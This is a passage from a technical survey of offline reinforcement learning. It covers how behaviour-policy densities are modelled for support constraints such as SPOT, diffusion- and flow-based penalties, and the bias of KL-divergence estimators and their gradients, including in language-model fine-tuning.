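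Wu, Tucker and Nachum compared the versions on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million transitions for each. The value penalty did slightly better in most cases, whichever divergence they used, but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. For each variant, they chose the best of 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty weight by running the trained policies in the simulator, which someone with only logged data cannot do. They also tested whether the critic's values could guide the choice, but these were a poor indicator of performance. A small advantage that depends on careful tuning may therefore be hard to obtain offline.

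*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) separated the two penalties more cleanly by giving the actor and the critic different weights on a squared-distance cloning penalty. The full method averaged 72.2 on D4RL's walking, maze and hand tasks. Removing the critic's penalty lowered the average to 71.5, and removing the actor's lowered it to 11.4. The actor's penalty seems to account for nearly all of the benefit, at least for this form of cloning.

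That result may depend on the rest of their design. The critic used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between a network's layers and, as Tarasov and colleagues note, can prevent extreme extrapolated values. Without it, the average fell to 38.0. *BRAC+* (2021) gives a mathematical argument that, under mild assumptions, the critic's learned Q-values can diverge even when the actor's update includes a behaviour penalty. To address this, it adds a penalty on the critic's gradient.

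*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (Kostrikov, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) defines the critic as the sum of log μ̂(a|s) and a learned offset, so an unlikely action has a low value unless its offset is large. It regularizes the offset with a gradient penalty. The sum has the same form as Q + λ log μ̂ with λ = 1, but it appears in the critic's targets as well as in the actor's objective. SPOT trains the critic with ordinary targets and applies the likelihood term only to the actor.

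## How is the behaviour policy learned, and how far can its likelihood be trusted?

SPOT's objective evaluates log μ(a|s) at the action the trained policy chooses. The dataset records which actions the behaviour policy took but not how probable they were, so a behaviour model μ̂ has to estimate the density. Continuous states make this harder because a dataset rarely contains the same state twice. A typical state has at most one recorded action, so the model's density for every other action depends on the actions recorded in neighbouring states.

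The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which maximizes the average log μ̂(a|s) over the logged state-action pairs. Models differ in which action distributions they can represent and in whether log μ̂(a|s) can be computed after training.

### Gaussians and mixtures

A Gaussian behaviour model is a network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each state. Its log-density follows exactly from the normal formula. When actions must lie between −1 and 1, the model can pass a normal variable *u* through the tanh function, as one variant of SPOT does. The log-density stays exact, with a correction for the way tanh compresses the range:

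$$\log\hat\mu(a\mid s)=\log\mathcal{N}\big(u;m(s),\sigma(s)^2\big)-\log(1-a^2),\qquad a=\tanh u.$$

Calculating the likelihood exactly helps little if the fitted distribution has the wrong shape. In the previous section's steering data, the logged commands cluster around −1 and +1, and a command of 0 drives into the obstacle. A single Gaussian fitted to these data has a log-density of −0.94 at 0 and −1.42 at −1 and +1, while the true values are −11.8 at 0 and about 0 at −1 and +1. A likelihood term based on this model would push the policy towards the obstacle.

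Wang, Jin and Montana (2024), in *Learning on One Mode*, use a Gaussian mixture instead:

$$\hat\mu(a\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i(s)\,\mathcal{N}\big(a;m_i(s),\sigma_i(s)^2\big),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i(s)$ sum to 1. The log-density is still exact, and two components fit the steering data perfectly. With enough components a mixture can approximate any density, but the designer has to choose their number in advance. Wang and colleagues then estimate the expected value of each component and imitate only actions from the best one, which avoids averaging over conflicting groups.

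### The conditional variational autoencoder

A conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) generates actions from a hidden variable *z*, drawn from a standard normal distribution p(z). A decoder network turns *z* and the state into a simple distribution over actions, p(a|z,s). Different values of *z* can lead to different groups of actions, so the overall distribution can be complicated. Its density is

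$$\hat\mu(a\mid s)=\int p(a\mid z,s)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

and this integral has no closed form. Most values of *z* have almost nothing to do with a given action, so averaging over random draws from p(z) would be very inefficient. An encoder network, q(z|a,s), therefore proposes values of *z* that could have produced the action. Multiplying and dividing by q, and then using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives

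$$\log\hat\mu(a\mid s)=\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(a\mid z,s)\,p(z)}{q(z\mid a,s)}\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(a\mid z,s)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the action from values of *z* sampled from the encoder, and the KL term penalises encoder distributions far from p(z). Training maximises the bound over both networks. The gap between the two sides is KL(q(z|a,s)‖p(z|a,s)), which is zero only when the encoder's distribution q(z|a,s) matches the model's posterior p(z|a,s).

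Averaging several draws before taking the logarithm narrows the gap. With L draws from the encoder, the estimate is

$$\log\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l,\qquad w_l=\frac{p(a\mid z_l,s)\,p(z_l)}{q(z_l\mid a,s)}.$$

Its expected value is still a lower bound, and Wu and colleagues cite a proof by Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov that the bound tightens as L grows. With L = 1, the bound is the ELBO. For example, suppose the ratio *w* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, so its average is 1 and the true log-density is 0. The expected estimate is then −0.83 with one draw, −0.42 with two and −0.12 with five.

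SPOT trains its VAE for 100,000 steps, then holds it fixed while training the policy. Wu and colleagues give the KL term a weight of 0.5 when training the VAE, instead of the weight of 1 it has in the evidence lower bound. For a decoder with a fixed noise level, this is equivalent to halving the noise variance. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) uses the same bound to estimate data support when fine-tuning a language model.

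### SPOT's comparison of density models

Wu and colleagues tested L = 1, 5 and 10 on the nine D4RL walking datasets, with three seeds each, and found similar returns. They therefore use L = 1, which also lets them calculate the KL term exactly instead of sampling it. They conclude that the ELBO is a good enough density estimator for these tasks. The bound could still be loose, because a gap of the same size at every action would add a constant to the objective and leave the best action unchanged. All three settings also share one VAE, so extra draws cannot correct a poor fit.

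Replacing the VAE with a tanh-Gaussian made more difference. Adding up the scores that Wu and colleagues report for each kind of dataset gives these totals:

| Datasets | SPOT with VAE | SPOT with Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (3) | 230.8 | 235.4 |
| Medium-replay (3) | 244.0 | 242.1 |
| Medium-expert (3) | 298.2 | 262.8 |
| Ant mazes (6) | 359.6 | 295.8 |

The Gaussian fell furthest behind the VAE on the medium-expert and maze datasets, and was never more than about 5 points behind on the others. The largest gap was on one of the medium-sized mazes, where the Gaussian scored 46.0 and the VAE 74.7. The Gaussian did better on the Hopper medium dataset, with 96.6 against 86.0. These scores are averages over five seeds for the Gaussian and ten for the VAE, and on some datasets they varied widely between seeds.

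Medium-expert data combine two distinct policies, so the same state can have two separate groups of actions, as in the steering example. Medium-replay data come from many policies, yet the Gaussian's total there was only 1.9 points lower, perhaps because successive versions of one policy differ so gradually that their actions form a single broad group. If so, mixed quality alone is not enough to make a more expressive model matter; the data must contain separate groups of actions.

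### A bound on the model's likelihood, not the behaviour policy's

Wu and colleagues describe the ELBO as a lower bound on log μ̂ and therefore, approximately, on log μ. The second step has no general guarantee. Averaged over the behaviour policy's own actions, the model's log-likelihood can't exceed the true one, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\log\mu(a\mid s)-\log\hat\mu(a\mid s)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\hat\mu)\ge 0.$$

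But the likelihood term evaluates the model at the trained policy's action, and μ̂ can exceed μ by any factor at a single action. In the steering example, the Gaussian overstates the density at 0 by a factor of more than 50,000, even though its log-likelihood is exact rather than a bound.

If an estimate never exceeded log μ, every action that passed a support constraint's density floor would have at least that much density under μ, and errors would only make the policy too cautious. The gap between the ELBO and log μ̂ has only this effect, but a badly fitted μ̂ can overestimate or underestimate μ.

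*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asserts that conditional VAEs estimate the behaviour density with considerable error, and uses a diffusion model instead. It also changes the penalty to a constant λ below the density threshold and zero above it, which removes SPOT's preference for common actions inside the support. The paper acknowledges that a small error in the estimated density near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off. In SPOT, an error of 0.1 in the log-density changes the objective by only 0.1λ.

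### More expressive models

A normalising flow is an invertible network *g* that turns a standard normal variable *z* into an action. Because each action comes from exactly one *z*, the log-density is exact:

$$\log\hat\mu(a\mid s)=\log\mathcal{N}(z;0,I)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g(z,s)}{\partial z}\right|,\qquad z=g^{-1}(a,s).$$

The determinant measures how much the network stretches space around *z*. Training maximises this log-density directly. Because the network must be smooth and invertible, it can't split one cloud of noise into two fully separate groups and leaves a thin bridge of density between them.

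Diffusion models drop the requirement of invertibility. Training adds noise to each logged action in N stages until almost nothing of the action remains, and a network learns to undo one stage at a time. To generate an action, the model starts from pure noise and takes N small denoising steps, each a draw from a normal distribution. Many paths can end at the same action, so the action's density is an integral over all of them, and that integral has no usable formula.

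Flow-matching models replace the random steps with a velocity field *v*. For a logged action *a*, random noise *z* and a time *t* between 0 and 1, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|v(s,t,x_t)-(a-z)\|^2\big],\qquad x_t=(1-t)z+ta.$$

The network learns the average direction from noise to data at each point. To generate an action, a solver starts at *z* and follows the velocity from t = 0 to t = 1. The density exists, but calculating it requires tracking how the flow stretches space along the whole path, and the policy's gradient would have to pass through that calculation at every update.

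| Behaviour model | How training fits it | Value of log μ̂(a\|s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | maximum likelihood | exact |
| Gaussian mixture | maximum likelihood | exact |
| Conditional VAE | maximises the ELBO | lower bound |
| Normalising flow | maximum likelihood | exact |
| Diffusion | learns to remove noise | lower bound, with suitable weights |
| Flow matching | regression on velocities | only by solving the flow equation |

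One way to work without the likelihood is to use the diffusion model's score, the gradient of its log-density, directly in the policy's update. The three methods below instead replace the likelihood with a quantity that is easier to calculate.

### KL divergence along the denoising path

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduce BDPO, in which both the policy and the behaviour model are diffusion models. They compare the two models' entire denoising paths, from pure noise to the finished action. Each step is a normal distribution, and at step *n* both models use the same standard deviation $\sigma_n$, so the divergence is a sum of squared differences between means:

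$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\|m_n^{\pi}(a^n)-m_n^{\hat\mu}(a^n)\|^2}{2\sigma_n^2}\right].$$

Here $a^n$ is the partly denoised action, and the average is over paths the policy generates. If the two means differ by 0.1 at a step whose standard deviation is 0.1, that step contributes 0.5.

The new penalty leaves the optimum where it was. Any divergence between paths splits into a part for where they end and a part for how they got there:

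$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\text{path}\mid a)\,\|\,\hat\mu(\text{path}\mid a))\big].$$

The last part is never negative, so the path penalty is at least as large as the ordinary one. A policy can make that part zero by reaching each action along the same distribution of paths as the behaviour model. Such paths exist for every distribution of actions, because the way noise is added to an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. The best policy is therefore still $\hat\mu\,e^{Q/\lambda}/Z$, the optimum of the reverse-KL objective, which includes the entropy term that SPOT leaves out.

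The result relates the policy to μ̂ but does not make μ̂ a better approximation of μ. It also assumes that the denoising steps can represent the optimum, which Gaussian steps do exactly only in the limit of infinitely many steps. In two-dimensional tests with 50 steps, BDPO's samples closely matched the known optimum on an eight-cluster dataset and a two-spiral dataset.

BDPO scored a total of 852.1 on the nine D4RL walking datasets and 502.0 on six ant mazes. SPOT scored 773.0 on the walking datasets. The best earlier diffusion method in Gao and colleagues' comparison scored 836.4 on the walking datasets and 459.9 on the mazes. Besides using the path penalty, BDPO trains ten critics and lowers its targets where they disagree, and at test time it generates ten actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

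A better-controlled comparison kept the same critics but replaced the diffusion policy with a Gaussian or deterministic one, retuning the penalty weight for each. On the two datasets tested, the simpler policies generally learned faster but often finished with lower scores. The form of the penalty also differed between policies, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the policy from that of the penalty.

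Fitting the behaviour model took about eight minutes on an RTX 4090 graphics card, a small part of the total time. To reduce computation in the rest of training, BDPO learns a value for partly denoised actions, which lets each policy update work on a single denoising step. An earlier method, Diffusion-QL, sends gradients back through the whole denoising path, so its computation grows with the number of steps. BDPO still has to generate complete paths to compute the critic's targets and whenever the finished policy acts.

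### Denoising error in place of likelihood

Chen, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Diffusion Policies Creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the diffusion model for scoring only and train a separate policy that produces an action in one step. Their method, DTQL, takes the policy's action, adds noise, and measures how well the behaviour model's denoiser *f* recovers it:

$$L_{\text{TR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\,t,\,z,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[w(t)\,\|f(\alpha_t a+\sigma_t z,\,t,\,s)-a\|^2\big].$$

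The factors $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of action and noise at time *t*, and w(t) weights the noise levels. Suppose the logged actions have mean 0 and the actions and added noise each have standard deviation 0.1. The best denoiser then halves its input. Its average squared error is 0.0025 for an action at 0 and 0.065 for an action five standard deviations away, because it moves the distant action towards the data.

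With the right weights, −½L_TR plus a constant is a lower bound on the average log μ̂ of the policy's actions, so minimising the loss resembles maximising SPOT's likelihood term. Chen, Wang and Zhou use a schedule that doesn't meet the condition for this bound. They chose it because it had improved the quality of generated images.

The weights on different noise levels can change which action has the lower loss. In the steering example, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, the error is about 0.26 for the command that hits the obstacle and 0.01 for a command of +1. With noise of standard deviation 3, the two groups overlap so much that the denoiser returns something near their average. The error is then about 0.10 for hitting the obstacle and 0.90 for +1. A schedule that gave enough weight to high noise levels would therefore give the lower loss to the command that hits the obstacle.

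DTQL averaged 88.7 on the walking datasets, slightly above Diffusion-QL's 88.0. On the ant mazes it averaged 73.6, compared with 69.6 for Diffusion-QL and 79.1 for IDQL, which picks actions from many diffusion samples. These scores are weak evidence about DTQL's trust-region loss by itself, because DTQL also trains its critic with implicit Q-learning, which keeps unlogged actions out of the targets, and adds a behaviour cloning term on the mazes. In a more direct comparison on the medium walking datasets, DTQL earned higher rewards with the trust-region loss than with a KL-based loss in its place.

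On a small maze, training took 3.3 hours on one RTX A5000 card, compared with 6.7 for Diffusion-QL. Nearly all of that saving came from training for half as many epochs, since a thousand steps took 21.8 seconds, compared with 24.1. The one-step policy made a larger difference after training, when a full run through the maze took 0.35 seconds of computation instead of 3.03.

### Flow anchoring

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning*, apply a similar idea to flow matching. An earlier method, FQL, solves the flow equation from a random *z* to obtain an action typical of the data, and penalises the squared distance between that action and the one-step policy's action for the same *z*. Solving the equation takes several network evaluations for every training example. Lee and colleagues' method, FAN, draws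 a straight line from *z* to the policy's action and compares its direction with the learned velocity at one random point on the line:

$$L_B(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|(\pi_\theta(s,z)-z)-v(s,t,x_t)\|^2\big],\qquad x_t=(1-t)z+t\,\pi_\theta(s,z).$$

This needs one evaluation of *v*. Lee and colleagues prove that the squared Wasserstein distance between the policy and the behaviour model (roughly, the least average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other) is at most $e^{2L}L_B$. The constant L limits how sharply the velocity can change between nearby points. They note that ordinary networks always have such a constant, but the multiplier $e^{2L}$ grows from about 7.4 for L = 1 to about 22,000 for L = 5, where the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

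A policy that minimises the anchoring loss also need not reproduce the behaviour policy. If the logged actions follow a standard normal distribution, the ideal velocity at a point *x* is (2t − 1)x/(t² + (1 − t)²). The policy that minimises the loss then maps *z* to (2/π)*z*, or about 0.64*z*, so its actions have a standard deviation of about 0.64, compared with 1 for the data. In this case, the penalty alone draws actions towards the centre of the data, though less strongly than SPOT's likelihood term does.

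FAN achieved the best score or came within 5% of it on seven of nine groups of tasks from D4RL and OGBench. It succeeded 100% of the time on one set of OGBench puzzle tasks, compared with 30% for FQL. On tasks with two cubes to move, it succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 69% for Value Flows, which has a more elaborate critic. Each FAN training update was 5 to 14 times faster than those of competing methods that also learn a distribution of returns, and FAN chose actions faster than every other method in the comparison.

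FAN's critic also differs from FQL's, so Lee and colleagues tested a version with FAN's critic and FQL's penalty. Flow anchoring did better, or came within 5% of the best, on four of five tasks. But flow anchoring penalised both the actor and the critic's targets, while the FQL penalty applied only to the actor, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of skipping the flow equation from the effect of the extra penalty.

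### High likelihood where there are no data

All these models share the weakness that they are trained on logged actions, or noisy versions of them, but then evaluated at whatever actions the policy produces. Maximum likelihood discourages density in regions without data only indirectly, because the density must integrate to 1 and any probability placed there leaves less for the logged actions.

That loss can be tiny. Suppose a model of the steering data is perfect except that it places 1% of its probability in a third group, centred on a command of 3, where the log contains no commands. The average log-likelihood of the data falls by only 0.01, which a test on held-out data could easily miss. But the model's log-density at 3 is about −3.9, while the true value is about −50. If the critic's estimate also increases with the command, with Q(a) = a, the objective Q + λ log μ̂ is higher at the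 false group than at either real one whenever λ is below about 0.5.

Such errors do more harm than their average size suggests, because maximising the objective pushes the actor towards actions whose likelihood the behaviour model overestimates, just as it does towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. The penalty works best when the two networks make errors in different regions, but both are trained on the same log and so have to extrapolate in the same regions.

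Some methods use the behaviour model to generate candidate actions rather than to score them. EMaQ, which Wu and colleagues describe as an alternative to SPOT, draws N actions from the model and takes the one with the highest Q-value. Errors in the model still cause trouble. If it places 1% of its probability on actions the behaviour policy would not take, a hundred draws will include at least one of them 63% of the time. But with sampling, the risk depends on the total probability misplaced, so a narrow spike of very high density does no extra harm.

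Much of the evidence that likelihood can be a poor guide to familiarity comes from research on images. Chen, Wang and Zhou cite Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) to argue that the most likely inputs of high-dimensional generative models often look unlike typical images. Part of the reason is geometric and applies even to a perfect model. In a standard normal distribution with *d* dimensions, the log-density at the centre is d/2 higher than that of an average sample, yet samples almost never fall near the centre when *d* is large. The difference is 1,536 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, but only 3 for the six joint torques of HalfCheetah, so this geometric effect should be much weaker for robot actions.

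Chen, Wang and Zhou also report that two image-generation projects, DreamFusion and SiD, got unrealistic results with gradients like those of the trust-region loss. They attribute this to a lack of diversity, which they expect to matter less in reinforcement learning, where one good action per state is enough. But producing unrealistic images is a different failure from producing a narrow range of images. The unrealistic images suggest that following the loss can produce outputs unlike the data, which a behaviour penalty should prevent.

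These papers give little direct evidence that an action model's likelihood can be trusted. Chen, Wang and Zhou plotted their loss over two-dimensional data and found that, at low noise, it was smallest on the data and high elsewhere. That is reassuring, but two dimensions are easy to cover, and the plots involve no change of state. Wu and colleagues estimated the behaviour density of SPOT's chosen actions on robot tasks, using 500 draws per estimate for accuracy. They used the same VAE to train the policy and to estimate the density, so an action whose density the VAE overestimated would have looked well supported. A stronger test would keep the data-collecting policy, which is possible in simulation, and compare its true density with the model's estimate at the actions the trained policy chooses.

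## How is the objective estimated by sampling?

With a behaviour model fitted, a program can compute Q + λ log μ̂ for any one state and action. The objective is the average of that quantity over the states in the log and, for a stochastic policy, over the actions the policy might take:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[f(s,a)\big],\qquad f(s,a)=Q_\phi(s,a)+\lambda\log\hat\mu(a\mid s).$$

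Each update estimates this average from random samples. States are sampled from the log, which doesn't depend on θ, so sampling them only adds noise. Actions sampled from the policy are harder, because their distribution changes with θ and a correct gradient has to account for that change. Some methods instead sample actions from the behaviour model, which stays fixed while the policy trains but may rarely produce the highest-value actions.

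### The minibatch estimate and the training loop

SPOT's policy gives one action per state, so the inner average disappears. For a batch of B states, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\theta)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\frac{Q_\phi(s_i,a_i)}{c}+\lambda\log\hat\mu(a_i\mid s_i)\Big],\qquad a_i=\pi_\theta(s_i),\quad c=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}|Q_\phi(s_i,a_i)|.$$

The program must treat c as a constant when it differentiates. Otherwise, if every Q-value in the batch were positive, the first part of the estimate would equal 1 whatever the actions, and the critic would have no influence on the policy.

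Wu and colleagues built SPOT on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in its targets. After fitting the VAE, the program repeats these steps a million times:

1. Draw 256 transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the log.
2. Choose an action a′ for each s′ with a slowly updated copy of the policy, and add noise with standard deviation 0.2, cut off at ±0.5.
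3. Compute the targets r + γQ(s′, a′) and move both critics' values for the logged pairs (s, a) towards them. Only this step uses the logged actions and rewards.
4. On every second pass, compute the policy's actions for the same 256 states, and feed each one to the critic and to the VAE. Adjust θ to increase Ĵ. The critic and the VAE keep their parameters here, but the gradient passes through them to reach the action.
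5. Move the slow copies of the networks 0.5% of the way towards the current ones.

The VAE adds a little noise of its own in step 4, because its likelihood bound uses a random draw of the hidden variable.

Dividing by c seems to be optional. On the six medium and medium-expert walking datasets, SPOT's scores add up to 529.0 with the division and 547.0 without it, though the second total comes from five seeds instead of ten.

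### Two gradients of the same average

A stochastic policy needs a gradient that accounts for the changing distribution of its actions. Reparameterisation writes the action as a function of θ and of noise that doesn't depend on θ. For a normal policy, a = m(s) + σ(s)ε, where ε is a standard normal variable. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s,\varepsilon}\big[(\partial a/\partial\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_a f(s,a)\big].$$

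The score-function estimator leaves the sampled action alone and differentiates its probability. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

This makes actions with a high f more probable. (The "score" in its name is the gradient of log π with respect to the parameters, not the gradient of log μ with respect to the action.) The two formulas have the same average but need different things:

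| | Reparameterisation | Score function |
|---|---|---|
| From the critic | slope with respect to the action | value |
| From the behaviour model | slope of log μ̂ | value of log μ̂ |
| From the policy | actions that vary smoothly with θ | a computable log π |
| Works for a short list of actions | no | yes |
| Works for a deterministic policy | yes | no |

Their noise also differs greatly. Suppose the behaviour model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, the critic's estimate is 10 + a, and λ = 1. The policy has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The exact gradient with respect to the policy's mean is −1.5, the sum of −2.5 from the likelihood term and +1 from the value term.

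| Estimator | Standard deviation of one sample | Samples needed to reduce the error to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reparameterisation | 2.5 | 3 |
| Score function | 103 | 4,700 |
| Score function with a baseline | 4.5 | 9 |

Most of the score function's noise comes from the constant 10, which carries no information about which action is better. Subtracting the average of f as a baseline removes that constant. The gradient stays correct because the gradient of log π averages to zero. With several samples per state, each sample's baseline can be the average of f over the other samples, which is called a leave-one-out baseline.

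Reparameterisation loses its advantage when the critic is rough. Adding an error of 0.05 sin(200a) to the critic in this example raises its mean squared error by only 0.00125 but changes its slope by up to 10 in either direction. The standard deviation of the reparameterised gradient rises to 7.5, while that of the score-function gradient with a baseline stays at 4.5. Critic training fits only values, so such slope errors are easy to miss. A stochastic policy at least averages over them, whereas a deterministic policy is updated using the slope at a single point.

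Reparameterisation also needs a penalty with a useful slope. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes a step-shaped penalty that is flat on both sides of its threshold, so it provides no gradient through the action unless the step is smoothed.

Wu and colleagues tried two stochastic versions of SPOT, based on the soft actor-critic algorithm. On the same six datasets, the version without an entropy term scored 503.6 in total and the version with one scored 458.1, compared with 529.0 for the deterministic policy. Nearly all of the shortfall came from Hopper, and the base algorithm changed along with the policy, so the scores are weak evidence about the gradient estimator.

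### Estimating a KL divergence

The reverse-KL objective also needs the average of log π(a|s) − log μ̂(a|s) over the policy's actions. This average has an exact formula when both distributions are normal, but for most other pairs it must be estimated by sampling. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares several estimators, written here with r = μ̂(a|s)/π(a|s) for an action drawn from π. The obvious one, −log r, is correct on average but often negative, even though the divergence never is.

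If the policy is N(0.1, 1) and the behaviour model is N(0, 1), where the first number is the mean and the second the variance, the true divergence is 0.1²/2 = 0.005. The log-ratio for a sampled action a is 0.1a − 0.005, which has a standard deviation of 0.1, or 20 times the divergence. Averaging n samples divides the standard deviation by √n, so the standard error equals the divergence at 400 samples.

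Schulman's alternative is r − 1 − log r. The ratio r averages to 1 under the policy, so adding r − 1 to −log r leaves the mean unchanged. The estimate is never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1. Adding r − 1 also cancels most of the fluctuation in −log r when r is close to 1. In the example, the standard deviation of the new estimate is about 0.007, and two samples give the accuracy that took 400 with −log r alone.

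The advantage of r − 1 − log r over the plain log-ratio shrinks as the distributions separate. For N(1, 1) against N(0, 1), the divergence is 0.5, and the standard deviations are 1.0 for the log-ratio and 0.85 for r − 1 − log r. Schulman's two examples give both distributions the same width, but in offline training the policy is often narrower than the behaviour model, and an action far from the policy's centre can then produce an enormous r. For normal distributions, r − 1 − log r has infinite variance if the policy's standard deviation is less than about 0.71 of the behaviour model's. The plain log-ratio works well when the policy is half as wide as the behaviour model and has the same centre. The divergence is then 0.32, and averaging three samples reduces the standard error to about that size.

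Both estimates require actions drawn from the current policy. Logged actions come from the behaviour policy, and averaging r − 1 − log r over them gives a non-negative number that is not the KL divergence in either direction (see PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* documentation). Rao–Blackwellisation is another way to reduce noise. It replaces part of the sampling with an exact average, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* applies it to language models.

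### When a good estimate has the wrong gradient

An estimate can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient when a program differentiates it. Let k be an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, split the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\hat\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

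The second part records how the distribution of sampled actions changes. If the program treats the sampled action as a fixed number, automatic differentiation misses this part and computes only the first. For the log-ratio, the first part is the gradient of log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. For r − 1 − log r, the first part is the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(μ̂‖π). Schulman's third estimate, ½(log r)², gives a biased value, but its first part is exactly the reverse-KL gradient.

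Reparameterisation avoids the omission because the noise has the same distribution whatever θ is. Any unbiased estimate then has an unbiased gradient, and ½(log r)² becomes the faulty one. For a policy with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and a behaviour model with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25, the correct gradient with respect to the policy's mean is 1.28. Differentiating each estimate gives these averages:

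| Estimate | Unbiased value? | Gradient with the action held fixed | Gradient through the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log r | yes | 0 | 1.28 |
| ½(log r)² | no | 1.28 | 2.51 |
| r − 1 − log r | yes | 2.00 | 1.28 |

The forward gradient of 2.00 points in the right direction, but combining it with a reward leads to a different policy. In the earlier three-action example at λ = 5, differentiating r − 1 − log r with the action held fixed leads to the forward-KL optimum, which takes the overvalued action 44% of the time instead of 5%. In Tang and Munos's experiment with 100 actions, training with this gradient also converged to the forward-KL optimum, and larger samples did not close the gap. When they tried to minimise the divergence alone by differentiating the log-ratio, the divergence rose, probably because the updates were a random walk.

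The larger tests used language models. Training these models often includes a penalty for diverging from an earlier version of the model, and their actions are tokens (words or parts of words) chosen from a list, which rules out ordinary reparameterisation. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that the correct and forward gradients gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence. The policy stayed close to its starting point, where the two directions of KL nearly agree. In a second test, they trained this model to match a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the forward gradient made little progress.

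*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two placements of the penalty while training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Adding an estimate to the loss keeps only the first part of the gradient, and subtracting it from the reward keeps only the second. Training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, but several runs were unstable with the log-ratio in the loss. With r − 1 − log r in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every penalty weight tested. In the example above, the second part alone is 1.28 − 2.00 = −0.72, so a step meant to reduce the divergence would push the policy away from the behaviour model, which may explain the collapse.

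The remaining combination, r − 1 − log r in the loss, is common because GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, adopted it. Training with it was stable in these tests. But at the lowest penalty weight, the 7-billion-parameter model scored a relative 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions outside its training when trained with the correct gradient.

The repair is simple. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, multiply an estimate by π/sg(π), where sg marks a number that the program must treat as a constant:

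$$k_4=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\mathrm{sg}(\pi_\theta(a\mid s))}\;\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}\right).$$

The fraction equals 1, so the value is still the log-ratio, but differentiating the fraction produces the missing ∇ log π. Multiplying r − 1 − log r by the same fraction corrects its gradient too. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead combines the value of r − 1 − log r with the gradient of ½(log r)².

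Even a correct gradient for each step in a sequence of decisions omits how an action affects the divergence at later steps. Choosing whether to include that effect is like choosing, in offline training, whether to penalise only the actor or also the critic's targets. Tang and Munos reduced the divergence between their two models faster when they included later steps. Zhang and Ba, who aimed for reward rather than a small divergence, found no benefit from including them in long reasoning tasks.

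### Weighted samples from a behaviour prior

Drawing actions from the behaviour model avoids these gradient problems. Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Keep Doing What Worked*, call that model a prior. For each state they draw M actions from it, weight each by its estimated value, and train the policy to imitate the weighted sample:

$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{Q(s,a_j)/\lambda}}{\sum_{i}e^{Q(s,a_i)/\lambda}},\qquad a_j\sim\hat\mu(\cdot\mid s).$$

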